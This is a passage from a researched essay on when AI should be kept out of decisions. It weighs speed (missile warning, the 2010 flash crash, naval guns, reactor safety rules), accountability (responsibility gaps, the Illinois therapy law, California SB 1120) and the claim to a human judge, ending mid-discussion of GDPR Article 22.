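When a person can't respond in the time available, a system with a human on the loop acts unchecked. A system with a human in the loop doesn't act in time, which may be just as bad. In 1987 two Iraqi missiles hit the frigate USS Stark and killed 37 sailors. The ship carried Phalanx, an automatic gun that shoots down missiles at close range, but the crew had left it on standby.

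Too little time for a human veto justifies excluding a machine only if the function needs such a veto and the machine is the reason time is short. Moor would deny that a veto is needed for a system with a good enough record. Excluding trading programs gives people more time when the programs create the deadline, but excluding a machine from the response to an incoming missile leaves a slower human with the same deadline.

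### Missile warning, a market crash and a ship under attack

A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast might take 10. Detection and briefing use up part of that time. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs of having six minutes to decide how to respond to a blip on a radar screen.

People have caught errors within such limits. In November 1979, data from a training exercise appeared on live American warning displays, and officers discovered the mistake within minutes by checking with the radar and satellite stations. The deadline is also partly self-imposed, because no presidential decision can stop the incoming missiles, and the president must hurry in order to launch land-based missiles before the attack destroys them. A state willing to rely on its submarines could give its leader hours to decide.

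The "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 was much faster. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* summarises the official US report. At 2:32 pm a fund's program began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index), worth about $4.1 billion in total. It sold at a rate of 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs trade in fractions of a second, bought and resold many of the contracts. This raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster.

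Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 the high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their holdings, and prices fell another 1.7 percent. Nobody could have diagnosed the problem in that time. The fund's staff had up to 13 minutes before then, but their program kept selling until 2:51, when the market was already recovering.

A ship's radar detects a missile skimming the waves only when it comes over the horizon, perhaps 25 kilometres away. A missile travelling at 300 metres per second then arrives in 83 seconds, and one travelling at 700 arrives in 36. A gun effective within 1.5 kilometres can fire at the slower missile for five seconds and at the faster one for two. An officer can decide beforehand to switch the gun on, and can switch it off after a mistake, but cannot judge each target.

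| Function | Time available | Does a human veto work? | What makes time short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile warning | 10 to 30 minutes, less detection and briefing | Sometimes | The missile's flight and plans for prompt retaliation |
| Trading at the worst of the crash | 15 seconds | No | The trading programs |
| Close-in defence of a ship | 36 to 83 seconds, of which the gun has 2 to 5 | Only over switching the gun on or off | The attacker |

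### Reactor rules that keep the operator out

Nuclear regulators use the same inequality to limit what people do. *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), the UK Office for Nuclear Regulation's guide for its inspectors, calls for safety systems to start automatically when a fault needs a response within about 30 minutes. Designers should not normally rely on an operator to act in that time. The Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association sets the same limit for existing reactors. Guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency suggests 30 minutes for control-room actions and 60 for actions elsewhere on the site.

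During this period, operators should not be able to switch off a safety system that is working correctly while the signal that triggered it continues. They may start a system early or step in if it fails. The restriction guards against errors like the one in the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, where operators misread how much water was in the reactor and so cut back emergency cooling that had started automatically.

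The 30-minute rule assumes that people are most likely to make mistakes just after an accident begins, when they are under stress and facing many alarms. According to ONR, the 30 minutes are not based on a measurement of how long operators need. Suppose operators would need 12 minutes to diagnose a fault and five to act. The designer must still allow 30 minutes before the action, for a total of 35. If the safety system has to start within 33 minutes, it should be automatic, even though the operators would probably finish in 17.

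Some simple tasks are exceptions. A crane driver who is already at the controls and only has to stop the crane may get credit for reacting sooner. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also expected that automating some operator actions would reduce the risk of core damage by removing the chance of operator error.

These rules favour machines over people, but not AI in particular. Speed is a reason to automate, but conventional automation is often fast enough. A simple circuit can shut down a reactor quickly, and the reasons for caution about using a neural network in a safety function still apply.

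### The Pentagon's exception for fast attacks

American weapons policy also allows for speed. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human in the loop, and CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* corrects an army colonel who had said that a person must authorise an engagement. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* explains that the appropriate level of judgment depends partly on the time available.

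Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. The directive waives this review for operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed ships and vehicles, or bases with people on them, against "time-critical or saturation attacks". A saturation attack sends more missiles or drones at once than the defenders can handle. The waiver covers only weapons aimed at objects such as missiles, not people. These weapons must still meet testing requirements and have clear procedures for switching them off.

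Speed is only part of the reason for the waiver. A neighbouring clause exempts supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, without mentioning time-critical attacks. The directive also does not apply to autonomous cyber capabilities, even though a cyberattack can happen faster than almost any physical one.

The text may soon change. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that President Trump ordered a rewrite in June 2026. The deadline was early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version. A Senate committee's draft defence bill would require autonomous weapons to include a way to intervene or terminate, and would prohibit AI outright from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon.

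An attacker usually has less need for speed than a defender, because the attacker chooses when to strike. Just Security describes the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril that can carry out a whole attack by itself. The company's chief executive said in 2023 that the drone still waits for an operator to decide whether to engage. But if the enemy jams the radio link, the operator may never learn that there is a decision to make, and so loses the veto even if the drone is slow.

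### When fast systems meet each other

A machine that reacts quickly may be safe on its own but dangerous near another one. Jürgen Altmann and Frank Sauer argued in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017) that opposing autonomous weapons could escalate a crisis before anyone intervened. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst, calls this a "flash war", by analogy with the flash crash.

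Suppose two rival fleets of armed drones patrol close together. One drone mistakes a glint of sunlight for a rocket launch and fires. The other fleet correctly detects an attack and fires back, and the first fleet correctly treats the return fire as an attack. After the initial error, both systems work as designed. Neither side could have tested for this exchange, because the test would have required the other side's software.

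Some invented numbers show why reaction time matters. If each shot provokes *r* shots in reply on average, each reply takes τ seconds, and people need *t* seconds to intervene, then by the time they do, the rate of fire has multiplied by about

$$r^{t/\tau}$$

If each shot draws 1.2 replies on average, each reply takes two seconds and intervening takes a minute, the rate of fire grows about 237-fold in that time. If each reply took 20 seconds, the rate would grow only 1.7-fold. If each shot drew fewer than one reply on average, the exchange would tend to die out, so limiting how strongly a system responds can be an alternative to slowing it down.

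No flash war has happened, and the evidence that one could is mostly by analogy. Navies have used Phalanx and similar guns for more than 40 years without starting one. But these guns shoot at incoming missiles and cannot reach whoever launched them, so their record is weak evidence about systems that would fire back at the source.

### Why a market can pause

The flash crash ended without anyone excluding machines from trading. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the CME exchange paused trading in E-Mini futures for five seconds, and prices then stabilised and began to recover. CME Group (2010) credits the pause with giving traders a chance to enter, change or cancel orders. It also points out that shares, which had no such safeguard, kept falling after the futures stopped. The company had an interest in praising its own safeguard, but the regulators also concluded that pauses can be effective.

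Five seconds is too short for most people to work out what is happening, so the pause probably helped mainly by letting programs reset and new orders arrive. Regulators soon added a longer pause. The new rule, described in CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), stopped trading in a share for five minutes across all US markets if its price had moved 10 percent in the previous five. Five minutes gives people a reasonable chance to notice, understand and act.

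A pause has to apply to everyone. During the crash, many firms' systems shut down separately, and as buyers disappeared, some shares traded for a penny. One firm withdrawing would have made little difference, but so many withdrew at once that they made the crisis worse.

Markets can pause trading for everyone because trades go through exchanges, which can stop all their customers at once. A short pause does little harm, and the exchanges can undo some of the damage. They cancelled more than 20,000 trades made on 6 May at prices more than 60 percent away from their earlier levels, but left many other bad trades in place.

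When a missile is fired at a ship, nobody can stop both sides at once, the missile keeps flying during any delay, and no one can reverse a death. If a navy made its close-in guns wait 20 seconds before firing, an enemy could exploit the delay by attacking that navy's ships.

States can still take steps before fighting starts to give themselves more time to decide. They can set up hotlines and keep rival forces further apart, although the extra distance helps only if sensors cover it. They can also allow a system to shoot down incoming missiles but require a person to approve any strike on the launcher. Interception has to happen in seconds, while a counterattack can often wait, so requiring approval only for the counterattack gives up little protection and removes the feedback that could lead to a flash war.

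### Functions that need deliberation

Speed is a reason for excluding AI when deliberation is part of the function and people can get more time for it. Deciding whether to retaliate, and above all whether to use nuclear weapons, requires someone to ask whether the warning is true, what the other side intends and whether striking back would help. A machine that answered in a second would leave no time to discover a mistake. A state can give people more time to decide by changing its forces and plans. The same reasoning applies to the official with 200 refusals to approve, because the office could hire more staff.

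Speed is a performance-based ground for exclusion to the extent that people need time to catch a machine's errors. If the machine were reliable enough, people would no longer need a veto, and its speed would be a benefit. Anyone who thinks a person should deliberate even then has to give a separate reason why deliberation matters, because speed is only a reason why there would be no time for it.

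When the function is to react quickly, speed gives little reason to exclude AI and may be a reason to exclude people. A ship would be less safe if a sailor had to approve every burst from its close-in gun, and a reactor would be less safe if an operator could cancel its emergency cooling. Anyone who wants to keep AI out of these functions has to show that it is unreliable or that a simpler machine can do the job.

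## Accountability as a reason for exclusion

According to the argument from accountability, AI should be excluded from a function if nobody would have to answer for its mistakes. Whether anyone would depends on what people mean by "responsible". A ship's captain who switches on an automatic gun, for example, cannot stop each burst, but may still have to answer for what it hits.

### Answering, paying and deserving blame

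Suppose a benefits office wrongly stops a disabled man's payments and he falls behind on his rent. He may want compensation, and he may want someone to explain the decision and correct it. If an official was careless, the man may also want that official to face reproach or a penalty. A person who owes the explanation is *answerable*, whoever owes the compensation is *liable*, and an official who did wrong without a good excuse is *blameworthy*.

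Responsibility for a harm can mean having to pay for it, having to explain it, or deserving blame for it, and a person or office can be responsible in one sense but not another. An office may have to pay even though nobody was careless, and an official can explain a predecessor's decision without deserving blame for it. A *responsibility gap* is a harm for which no person can fairly be held responsible because a machine made the decision, so there may be a gap in one of these senses but not in the others.

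*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) separates public bodies' duty to explain themselves from people's ordinary duty to give each other reasons. It also identifies a gap that opens before any harm occurs, when the people who design or use a system don't realise that preventing harm is their job, or lack the skill or motivation to do it.

### Matthias: machines that change after delivery

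Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control. To have control, they must know the relevant facts and be able to choose between alternatives. The instructions for use determine who has control of an ordinary machine. If a candle burns down a house in normal use, the owner is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

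A machine that keeps learning in use fits neither case. Matthias imagines a lift system that adapts to an office tower's traffic by trial and error. One day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings since installation. The manufacturer also could not have removed all such errors beforehand, because the system learns by making them.

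Matthias considers it unrealistic to stop using such machines. He wants morality and law to find a way to deal with the gap instead.

The lift example shows a gap only if responsibility requires predicting the particular mistake. The manufacturer could have foreseen that a system learning by trial and error would sometimes strand somebody, and could have added a fixed rule that no call waits longer than five minutes. Matthias thinks this statistical knowledge doesn't help because it can't rule out errors, but people are often responsible for risks they know only statistically. A company that sells brakes knowing that one set in a thousand will fail cannot excuse itself by saying it didn't know which car would crash. Matthias allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning, though he treats this as a separate point.

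### Sparrow: the programmer, the commander and the machine

The philosopher Robert Sparrow, in *Killer Robots* (2007), does argue for an exclusion. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The aircraft has not malfunctioned or mistaken them for something else. It has a reason, such as the cost of guarding prisoners, but not one that justifies killing them, and a human pilot who did the same would face a war crimes charge. The argument runs roughly as follows:

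1. An army may use a weapon only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers are not responsible unless they were negligent. They may have warned the army of the risk, and an autonomous system can make choices they neither predicted nor encouraged.
3. The commanding officer is not responsible, because the officer's orders influence the machine's choice of target but do not determine it.
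4. The machine is not responsible, because nobody can punish something that cannot suffer.
5. Armies may therefore not use such weapons.

Sparrow compares the programmers to parents whose children have left home. But a weapons manufacturer decides when its product is good enough to sell, and can withdraw it later. If the aircraft had attacked surrendering soldiers in simulations, selling it would have been reckless. The second premise holds only if careful testing gave no sign of the problem.

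The third premise is the most disputed. Himmelreich (2019) rejects the assumption that commanders have no control over whether autonomous weapons inflict harm, and argues that superiors can be responsible because they are in command. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, also looks to the military chain of command for a solution. An officer who sends out an autonomous aircraft chooses the place, time and limits of the mission, though not each target. Sending it to an area where the enemy is known to be surrendering is a different decision from sending it against warships at sea.

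Sparrow compares intelligent weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but are too young to bear full responsibility. He expects the weapons to be in the same position for the foreseeable future. But the comparison may support his critics, because the law can hold a commander responsible for putting someone, or something, into battle. In 2012 the International Criminal Court convicted Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader, of using children under 15 as soldiers. The conviction did not depend on who was responsible for each shot the children fired.

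The fourth premise is the hardest to dispute when applied to current machines. Engineers could retrain or delete the aircraft's software, but that is closer to repair than to punishment. Sparrow adds that a machine capable of the right kind of suffering would be a moral person, so sending it to war in place of soldiers would still put a moral person at risk.

That leaves the first premise, which Sparrow bases on respect for the enemy. If nobody accepts responsibility for killing people, he argues, the army treats them like vermin. He also accepts that nobody is responsible for some accidents, and objects only to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible. This is a large concession, because if the manufacturer tested the aircraft properly and officers used it within known limits, killings for which nobody was responsible might be rare.

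Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller reply by comparing such cases to the collapse of a bridge whose builders took every reasonable precaution, where society accepts that nobody is to blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this assumes what is in dispute, because it is unclear whether anyone can set standards of reasonable care for AI as engineers have for bridges. They are right that the comparison is premature. But missing standards are a reason to exclude such weapons only until someone writes them, and Sparrow's argument was supposed to justify more than a temporary exclusion.

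### Accepting responsibility in advance

Somebody can close a responsibility gap by accepting responsibility before anything goes wrong. Sparrow considers holding the officer responsible for whatever the weapon does, but objects that this risks punishing people for things they could not control. This is a strong objection to punishing the officer but a weak one to making the officer liable for damages, because paying for harm does not imply guilt.

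The philosopher John Danaher notes in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016) that the law already has ways to compensate victims when nobody could have foreseen the harm. Under strict liability, a company pays for the damage its product causes even if it took reasonable care. Public insurance funds could also pay.

Strict liability can also preserve the incentive to be careful. Suppose a hospital's AI system harms one patient in 10,000, and each case causes $500,000 in damage on average. That is $50 per patient treated. An extra safeguard costing $20 per patient would halve the harm. If the hospital pays only for harm it could have foreseen, it may pay nothing, and in that case it has no financial reason to buy the safeguard. Under strict liability it pays for all the harm, so spending $20 per patient on the safeguard saves it $25 in damages.

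People can also agree in advance to answer for a system, and the system's records may make it easier for them to do so. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, argues that an AI system can record the information it considered and the options it rejected, often more objectively than a person would. Such a record would help investigators judge whether a commander ignored a warning, but it would be less useful for explaining why an opaque model made its recommendation.

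Agreeing to accept blame does not by itself make a person blameworthy. If a doctor signs a form accepting blame for whatever a program does, and the program then fails in a way no one could have expected, the doctor has still done nothing wrong. A doctor who signed without asking how the program had performed in tests could deserve blame for signing, rather than for the program's failure.

### Organisations have gaps without AI

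Responsibility gaps are older than AI. In a large organisation, many people may each contribute a little to a disaster that none of them intended or could have prevented alone. Political theorists call this the *problem of many hands*. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that automated driving involves a driver, a carmaker, several software suppliers, other drivers whose data trained the system, and the agencies that set standards and license drivers. Each may have a legitimate excuse after a crash.

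If gaps of this kind justified categorical exclusion, they would also justify keeping large companies and government departments out of many functions, which few people would accept. A defender of exclusion could reply that AI can make the problem worse, and that the problem's existence is no reason to allow that. Officials who met claimants used to have considerable discretion over benefits. When a government automates those decisions, much of that discretion passes to programmers and data analysts, who often work for private contractors and seldom meet the public. A claimant whose file contains an error may not be able to find out whom to ask about it.

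The government created this gap in answerability by the way it organised the work. It could keep the software and close much of the gap by giving one official the duty to explain each decision, access to the contractor's records and the authority to reverse mistakes.

### When people look for someone to blame

The gap in blame, which Danaher calls the *retribution gap*, remains the hardest to close. Psychological experiments suggest that people who suffer harm look for a culprit who deserves punishment and try to fit the punishment to the degree of fault. As robots cause more harm, people will look for culprits among the robots and their makers, but often neither will deserve punishment. Danaher presents this as a mismatch between what people want and what justice allows, not as an objection to autonomous robots.

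This mismatch can be dangerous because people may blame whoever is available. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish described the danger in a 2019 article, *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. According to Elish, the nearest human operator of an automated system may absorb the blame in a similar way, protecting the technology and the company behind it, even though the operator had little control over what happened.

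One of Elish's cases is the accident at Three Mile Island, after which investigators put much of the blame on the operators who cut back the cooling. A relief valve was stuck open, but the operators had relied on a light that seemed to show it was closed. The light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it.

In a more recent and less clear-cut case, an Uber test car driving itself in Arizona killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across the road. According to the police, the backup driver had been streaming a television show. She had some control, because she could have braked, but she had the least influence over how the system worked. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received a criminal penalty. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, although its engineers had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving and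 had not designed the software to expect pedestrians outside a crossing.

Elish's argument is a serious problem for rules that merely require a human in the loop. A crumple zone leads people to think they have found the culprit, so the company has less reason to fix the system than it would under a responsibility gap, where people at least know that nobody has taken the blame.

### Illinois: therapy only from a licensed person

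Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* has, since 1 August 2025, barred anyone from offering therapy to the public in the state, including through AI on the internet, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The law therefore excludes unlicensed people as well as machines, but only people can qualify for a licence. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000.

Licensed therapists may use AI to schedule appointments, process bills, keep records and therapy notes, and find referrals. They may also use it to analyse anonymised data on clients' progress, subject to their review. If a therapist records or transcribes a session and uses AI in this supporting work, the therapist must first give the client written notice and obtain consent. The therapist keeps "full responsibility" for everything the system produces.

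Therapists may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients, or detect emotions or mental states. AI may not generate treatment plans unless the therapist reviews and approves them, which implies a conditional permission to draft them. The bans on therapeutic communication and emotion detection are categorical, because neither better software nor a therapist's approval would make these uses lawful.

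The ban on detecting mental states could have perverse results. Suppose a therapist wants software to scan clients' messages between sessions and flag any that suggest a risk of suicide. The therapist would read each flagged message and decide what to do, so it would be clear who was responsible. On its face, the Act still prohibits this. Its ban isn't limited to biometric data, unlike the EU ban on emotion recognition as the European Commission reads it.

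Accountability does not explain such a strict rule, and Bob Morgan, the state representative who introduced the bill, gave a different reason for it. He said that people in crisis had unknowingly turned to AI for help and that it had pushed them towards dangerous behaviour, according to Capitol Fax's *It’s a law* (2025). This performance-based ground would lapse if a therapy program proved safe.

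The Act also exempts self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy, and it defines therapeutic communication as taking place in a clinical or professional setting. A general chatbot that comforts someone may therefore fall outside the Act, with no therapist responsible for what it writes.

### California: a clinician must refuse the care

California's SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, concerns health insurers' decisions about whether the care a doctor requests is medically necessary. West Hawaii Today's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance* (2025) reports that insurers in the state denied about a quarter of all claims in 2024. Supporters quoted by the California State Senate said an algorithm does not fully understand a patient's history and can make erroneous or biased decisions.

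The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024), provides that AI "shall not deny, delay, or modify health care services" on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may determine medical necessity. That person must consider the requesting doctor's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances.

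Insurers may still use AI in the review to sort requests, analyse records and recommend a refusal. The software must use the patient's own clinical information and may not rely solely on group data. Regulators must be able to inspect it, and the insurer must periodically review its performance.

The statute is less clear about whether AI may approve care by itself. The ban mentions only denials, delays and modifications, and another provision allows for approvals by an insurer's ordinary staff. But the statute also lets only a clinician determine medical necessity, and that rule could cover approvals too. The lawyers Brown and Grimm (2025) read it that way in *Healthcare AI 2025*. The narrower reading fits the law's purpose better, because a patient rarely needs protection from an insurer that agrees to pay.

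| | Illinois: therapy | California: insurers' review of care |
|---|---|---|
| What AI may do | Administration, notes, referrals, draft plans for approval | Analyse records, recommend a decision, perhaps approve care |
| What AI may not do | Communicate therapeutically with clients, detect emotions, decide independently | Deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity |
| Who is responsible | The licensed therapist | The licensed clinician who makes the decision |
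| Does the rule relax if AI improves? | No | No |

California reserved decisions to deny care for licensed clinicians before SB 1120, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The older law barred any "individual" without the right licence from denying care. That wording may have left room to argue that software was not covered, but SB 1120 removes that argument.

California's rule categorically excludes software from one step, the decision to refuse care. Suppose an insurer's software recommends refusing a scan and drafts the reasons. A physician who reads the file and agrees may lawfully issue the refusal, but approving the draft without opening the file breaks the law, even though the patient would receive the same letter. Whether the physician does more than sign depends on how the insurer runs the review. The provisions on health plans set no minimum time per file and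 do not protect a physician who often overrules the software.

They do include one useful safeguard. An insurer's letter to a doctor refusing, delaying or modifying care must give the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. The doctor can then call and ask for the reasons, which a reviewer who never read the file will find hard to give.

### Legal personhood for AI

Another proposal is to make the AI system itself responsible by giving it legal personhood, so that it could own money and people could sue it. Pope Leo XIV argued against this in an address to AI scientists on 30 October 2026, warning that personhood could hide the responsibility of the humans involved and leave anyone the system harmed facing "a faceless entity" (quoted in Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development*).

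Making AI systems legal persons need not leave victims without compensation, since companies are legal persons and routinely compensate people. But victims could go uncompensated if developers gave an AI system few assets. If a system holding $10,000 caused $1 million of damage and its developer had no further liability, the victim would bear almost all the loss. Compulsory insurance could cover that loss, but strict liability for the developer or operator would do the same without creating a new kind of legal person.

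Leo's objection is more convincing about answering for harm than about paying for it. A company has directors whom a court can question, whereas an AI system with legal personhood might shield the people who chose to use it from having to answer to the victim. The system might produce an explanation, but it could not explain why those people thought it was fit for the job.

In the same speech, Leo said that certain decisions must never be delegated. He then called for effective, informed and responsible human control over decisions about life, freedom and the use of force (Leo XIV, 2026, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, official Italian text). Read alone, that requirement would permit a good deal of AI, as long as the person in charge really had control.

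### A named person with the power to refuse

Accountability is usually a reason to require that a person answer for each important decision, and only occasionally a reason to exclude AI. That person needs enough information and time to judge the decision, and the authority to refuse without being punished. An official who has to approve 200 benefits refusals a day can sign every letter but cannot properly answer for most of them. The office should give that official fewer files or stop using the software for refusals. Where people cannot judge each action, as with the ship's gun, someone should answer for the decision to switch the system on and for the limits set on it.

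The decision to launch nuclear weapons shows why accountability is sometimes the wrong argument for an exclusion. If a leader handed that decision to a machine and it launched by mistake, there would be little doubt about whom to blame. China's formula that people must take the "ultimate responsibility" could be fully satisfied even though millions of people had died. The case for keeping AI out of that decision therefore has to rest on other grounds.

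Accountability can be a performance-based or a principle-based ground for exclusion, depending on the kind of responsibility at stake. The concern that no one could be blamed for wrongful harm is performance-based, because it would not arise if AI never did wrong. Sparrow's demand that someone accept responsibility for every killing is principle-based, because it applies even to lawful killings. But this demand does not exclude AI if an officer can meet it by deciding to use the weapon. A defender of exclusion would have to show that the officer must also choose each person who dies, and the demand for responsibility alone does not establish that.

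To test whether it has found a responsible person or only a signatory, an institution can offer people the role along with the system's full record and a real right to decline. If no competent person accepts, the institution should not use the system. The exclusion would last only until a better system or better evidence persuaded someone competent to accept.

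## The claim to a human decision

Some people would keep an AI system out of certain decisions even if a competent person accepted responsibility for it and it passed every other test. They believe that letting a machine make these decisions wrongs the person affected, even if the decision is correct.

Imagine that a program tries a man for benefit fraud. He is guilty, and the program convicts him and orders him to do 100 hours of unpaid work. It gives its true reasons in plain language. A higher court can quash the conviction before he starts the work, an insurer would compensate him for any mistake, and a senior judge who studied the program's record has agreed to answer for its use. A human court would have given the same verdict and sentence.

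The man can still complain that no human considered whether he deserved to be condemned, even though he cannot complain of error, secrecy or permanent harm and knows whom to hold responsible. Holding the senior judge accountable doesn't address this complaint, because the judge answers for the choice of program but never thought about the man.

The complaint would be silly for many decisions, such as a cash machine's refusal of a withdrawal from an empty account. A conviction is different because it publicly blames the man, and it is doubtful whether a program can blame anyone. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) argue that decisions about people involve special moral and emotional considerations that the usual case for replacing flawed humans with machines leaves out. Anyone who defends a claim to a human decision has to explain which decisions are like the conviction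 and which are like the cash machine's refusal.

### Judgment by someone who could be in the dock

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, offer the best-developed explanation. Their argument would hold even if machines produced better results than people in every respect.

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson argue from democratic equality that citizens govern themselves only if the people who pass judgment could be judged in the same way. A juror who convicts a neighbour of fraud could face a jury next year under the same law. That possibility gives the juror a reason to take care, and it makes the verdict something citizens do to one another as equals. A program cannot be charged or imprisoned, so its verdicts come from outside the group it judges. On their account, the legal system will not be ready for robot judges until it has robot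 defendants.

Many human judges could not change places with the people before them either. An immigration judge who is a citizen cannot be deported, and no juvenile court judge is young enough to be a defendant there. If role reversal must be actually possible, both courts fail the test. A defender could reply that the immigration judge might have been born abroad and that the juvenile court judge was once fifteen. Both courts then pass, but the argument now depends more on a shared human condition than on equal exposure to the law, which brings it close to Weizenbaum's claim about alien bases for decisions.

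*Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* (Ebrahimi Afrouzi, 2023) replies that role reversal matters for human judges because it serves other ends, which AI judges might achieve without it. One such end is presumably to stop people in power from imposing harsh rules they will never face. Legislators who could be sentenced by a program they adopt have much the same reason for restraint as a juror who could one day be a defendant.

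A later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, 2023), adds that role reversal makes mercy easier, and that nobody could automate mercy even in principle. A program could shorten every tenth prison sentence, but that would be a lottery rather than mercy. A merciful judge gives up a punishment that the law allows, perhaps after imagining having done what the defendant did.

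The argument from mercy is attractive, but judges may find it easiest to imagine being people like themselves, in which case mercy goes mostly to defendants who resemble them. Mercy can also come after the verdict. A court could let a program convict and sentence defendants, and give a person the power to reduce sentences but never to increase them. The argument therefore supports reserving one step for people, and would leave most of the function to the program.

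### Huq's alternative: a well-calibrated machine

The legal scholar Aziz Huq doubts that there is a general right of this kind. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, considers four possible justifications:

- accuracy across the whole population;
- people's interest in taking part in decisions about them and receiving reasons;
- the worry that a machine's decision is not properly reasoned or fitted to the individual;
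- harmful effects on people other than the one being judged.

Huq finds that none of these arguments justifies a general right to a human decision. Human decisions often fail the same tests. An official who refuses a claim after two minutes with the file has not heard the claimant, and a judge who thinks young men reoffend is generalising just as a program does.

Huq would usually prefer a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" that a person could enforce in court. In statistics, a program is calibrated if its probabilities match what happens. If it gives a group of defendants a 20 percent risk of missing their court date, about 20 percent of them should miss it. Calibration alone does not make a program useful. If 10 percent of all defendants miss their dates, a program that gives everyone a 10 percent risk is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell one defendant from another. Huq means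 more than statistical calibration, since the right is also meant to deal with due process, privacy and discrimination.

A right to a human decision can also do harm. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg et al., 2018) compared New York judges' bail decisions with those of a trained model. In simulations, the model could reduce missed court dates by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9 percent fewer people without increasing missed dates. If the larger figure is even roughly right, insisting on a human judge would have kept thousands of people in jail unnecessarily, most of whom would probably have preferred to let the model decide.

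Huq's conclusion conflicts less with the role-reversal argument than it appears to. Huq rejects a general justification for the claim to a human decision, while Brennan-Marquez and Henderson want to protect only certain spheres of human judgment. One could consistently let a program decide who gets bail, which is largely a matter of prediction, and leave the question of guilt to a jury.

### Whether people want a human judge

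Lat notes in *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them (Yet)* that some research finds people think human judges are fairer than AI ones. Gizem Yalcin and colleagues tested this in *Perceptions of Justice by Algorithms* with two experiments on 1,822 people and a pooled analysis of 3,039. Participants accepted that an algorithm would be cheaper and faster, but they trusted a human judge more and were more willing to go to court before one. Trust in the algorithm was especially low in emotionally complex cases.

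Other results are more favourable to AI. Theo Araujo and colleagues gave 958 Dutch adults scenarios about decisions in the media, health and justice. The participants had mixed views about automated decisions in general, but they often rated particular decisions by AI as highly as those by human experts, or higher. Someone who expects officials to be prejudiced could have good reason to choose AI.

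It matters why people prefer a human decision. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray (2018) found that people disliked machines making moral decisions even when the decisions turned out well, which suggests that they object to more than poor performance. But in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia found that the preference for human judges came more from beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness than from doubts about whether a machine could understand a person's point of view. Giving people a hearing and a decision they could understand narrowed the gap between human and machine judges. A preference of that kind could fade as machines improve, and The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* suggests that the public may in time call for decisions made by AI.

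These experiments measure what people think is fair, which doesn't settle whether a machine judge wrongs anyone, but they do raise the question of who may waive the claim to a human decision. If being judged by a machine wrongs only the defendant, a defendant who prefers the machine should be free to choose it, and the rule should give defendants the right to ask for a human judge. If the wrong is to democratic equality, as Brennan-Marquez and Henderson believe, one defendant's consent does not remove it, and a categorical exclusion makes more sense.

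### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

European law mostly lets people waive the claim. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The exceptions are wide. A company may automate a decision if it is necessary for a contract or the person has explicitly consented, and EU or national law may authorise other automated decisions. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

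Tech Policy Press' *Human in the loop systems are no panacea for AI accountability* describes this as effectively a human-in-the-loop requirement. This slightly overstates the protection, because a person steps in only on request, after the automated decision. In those cases, Article 22 conditionally permits automated decisions and gives people the right to have a human review them.

The obvious way to avoid Article 22 is to have an employee sign whatever the system proposes. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a version of this in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA gave them a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a number and that the bank had made the decision.

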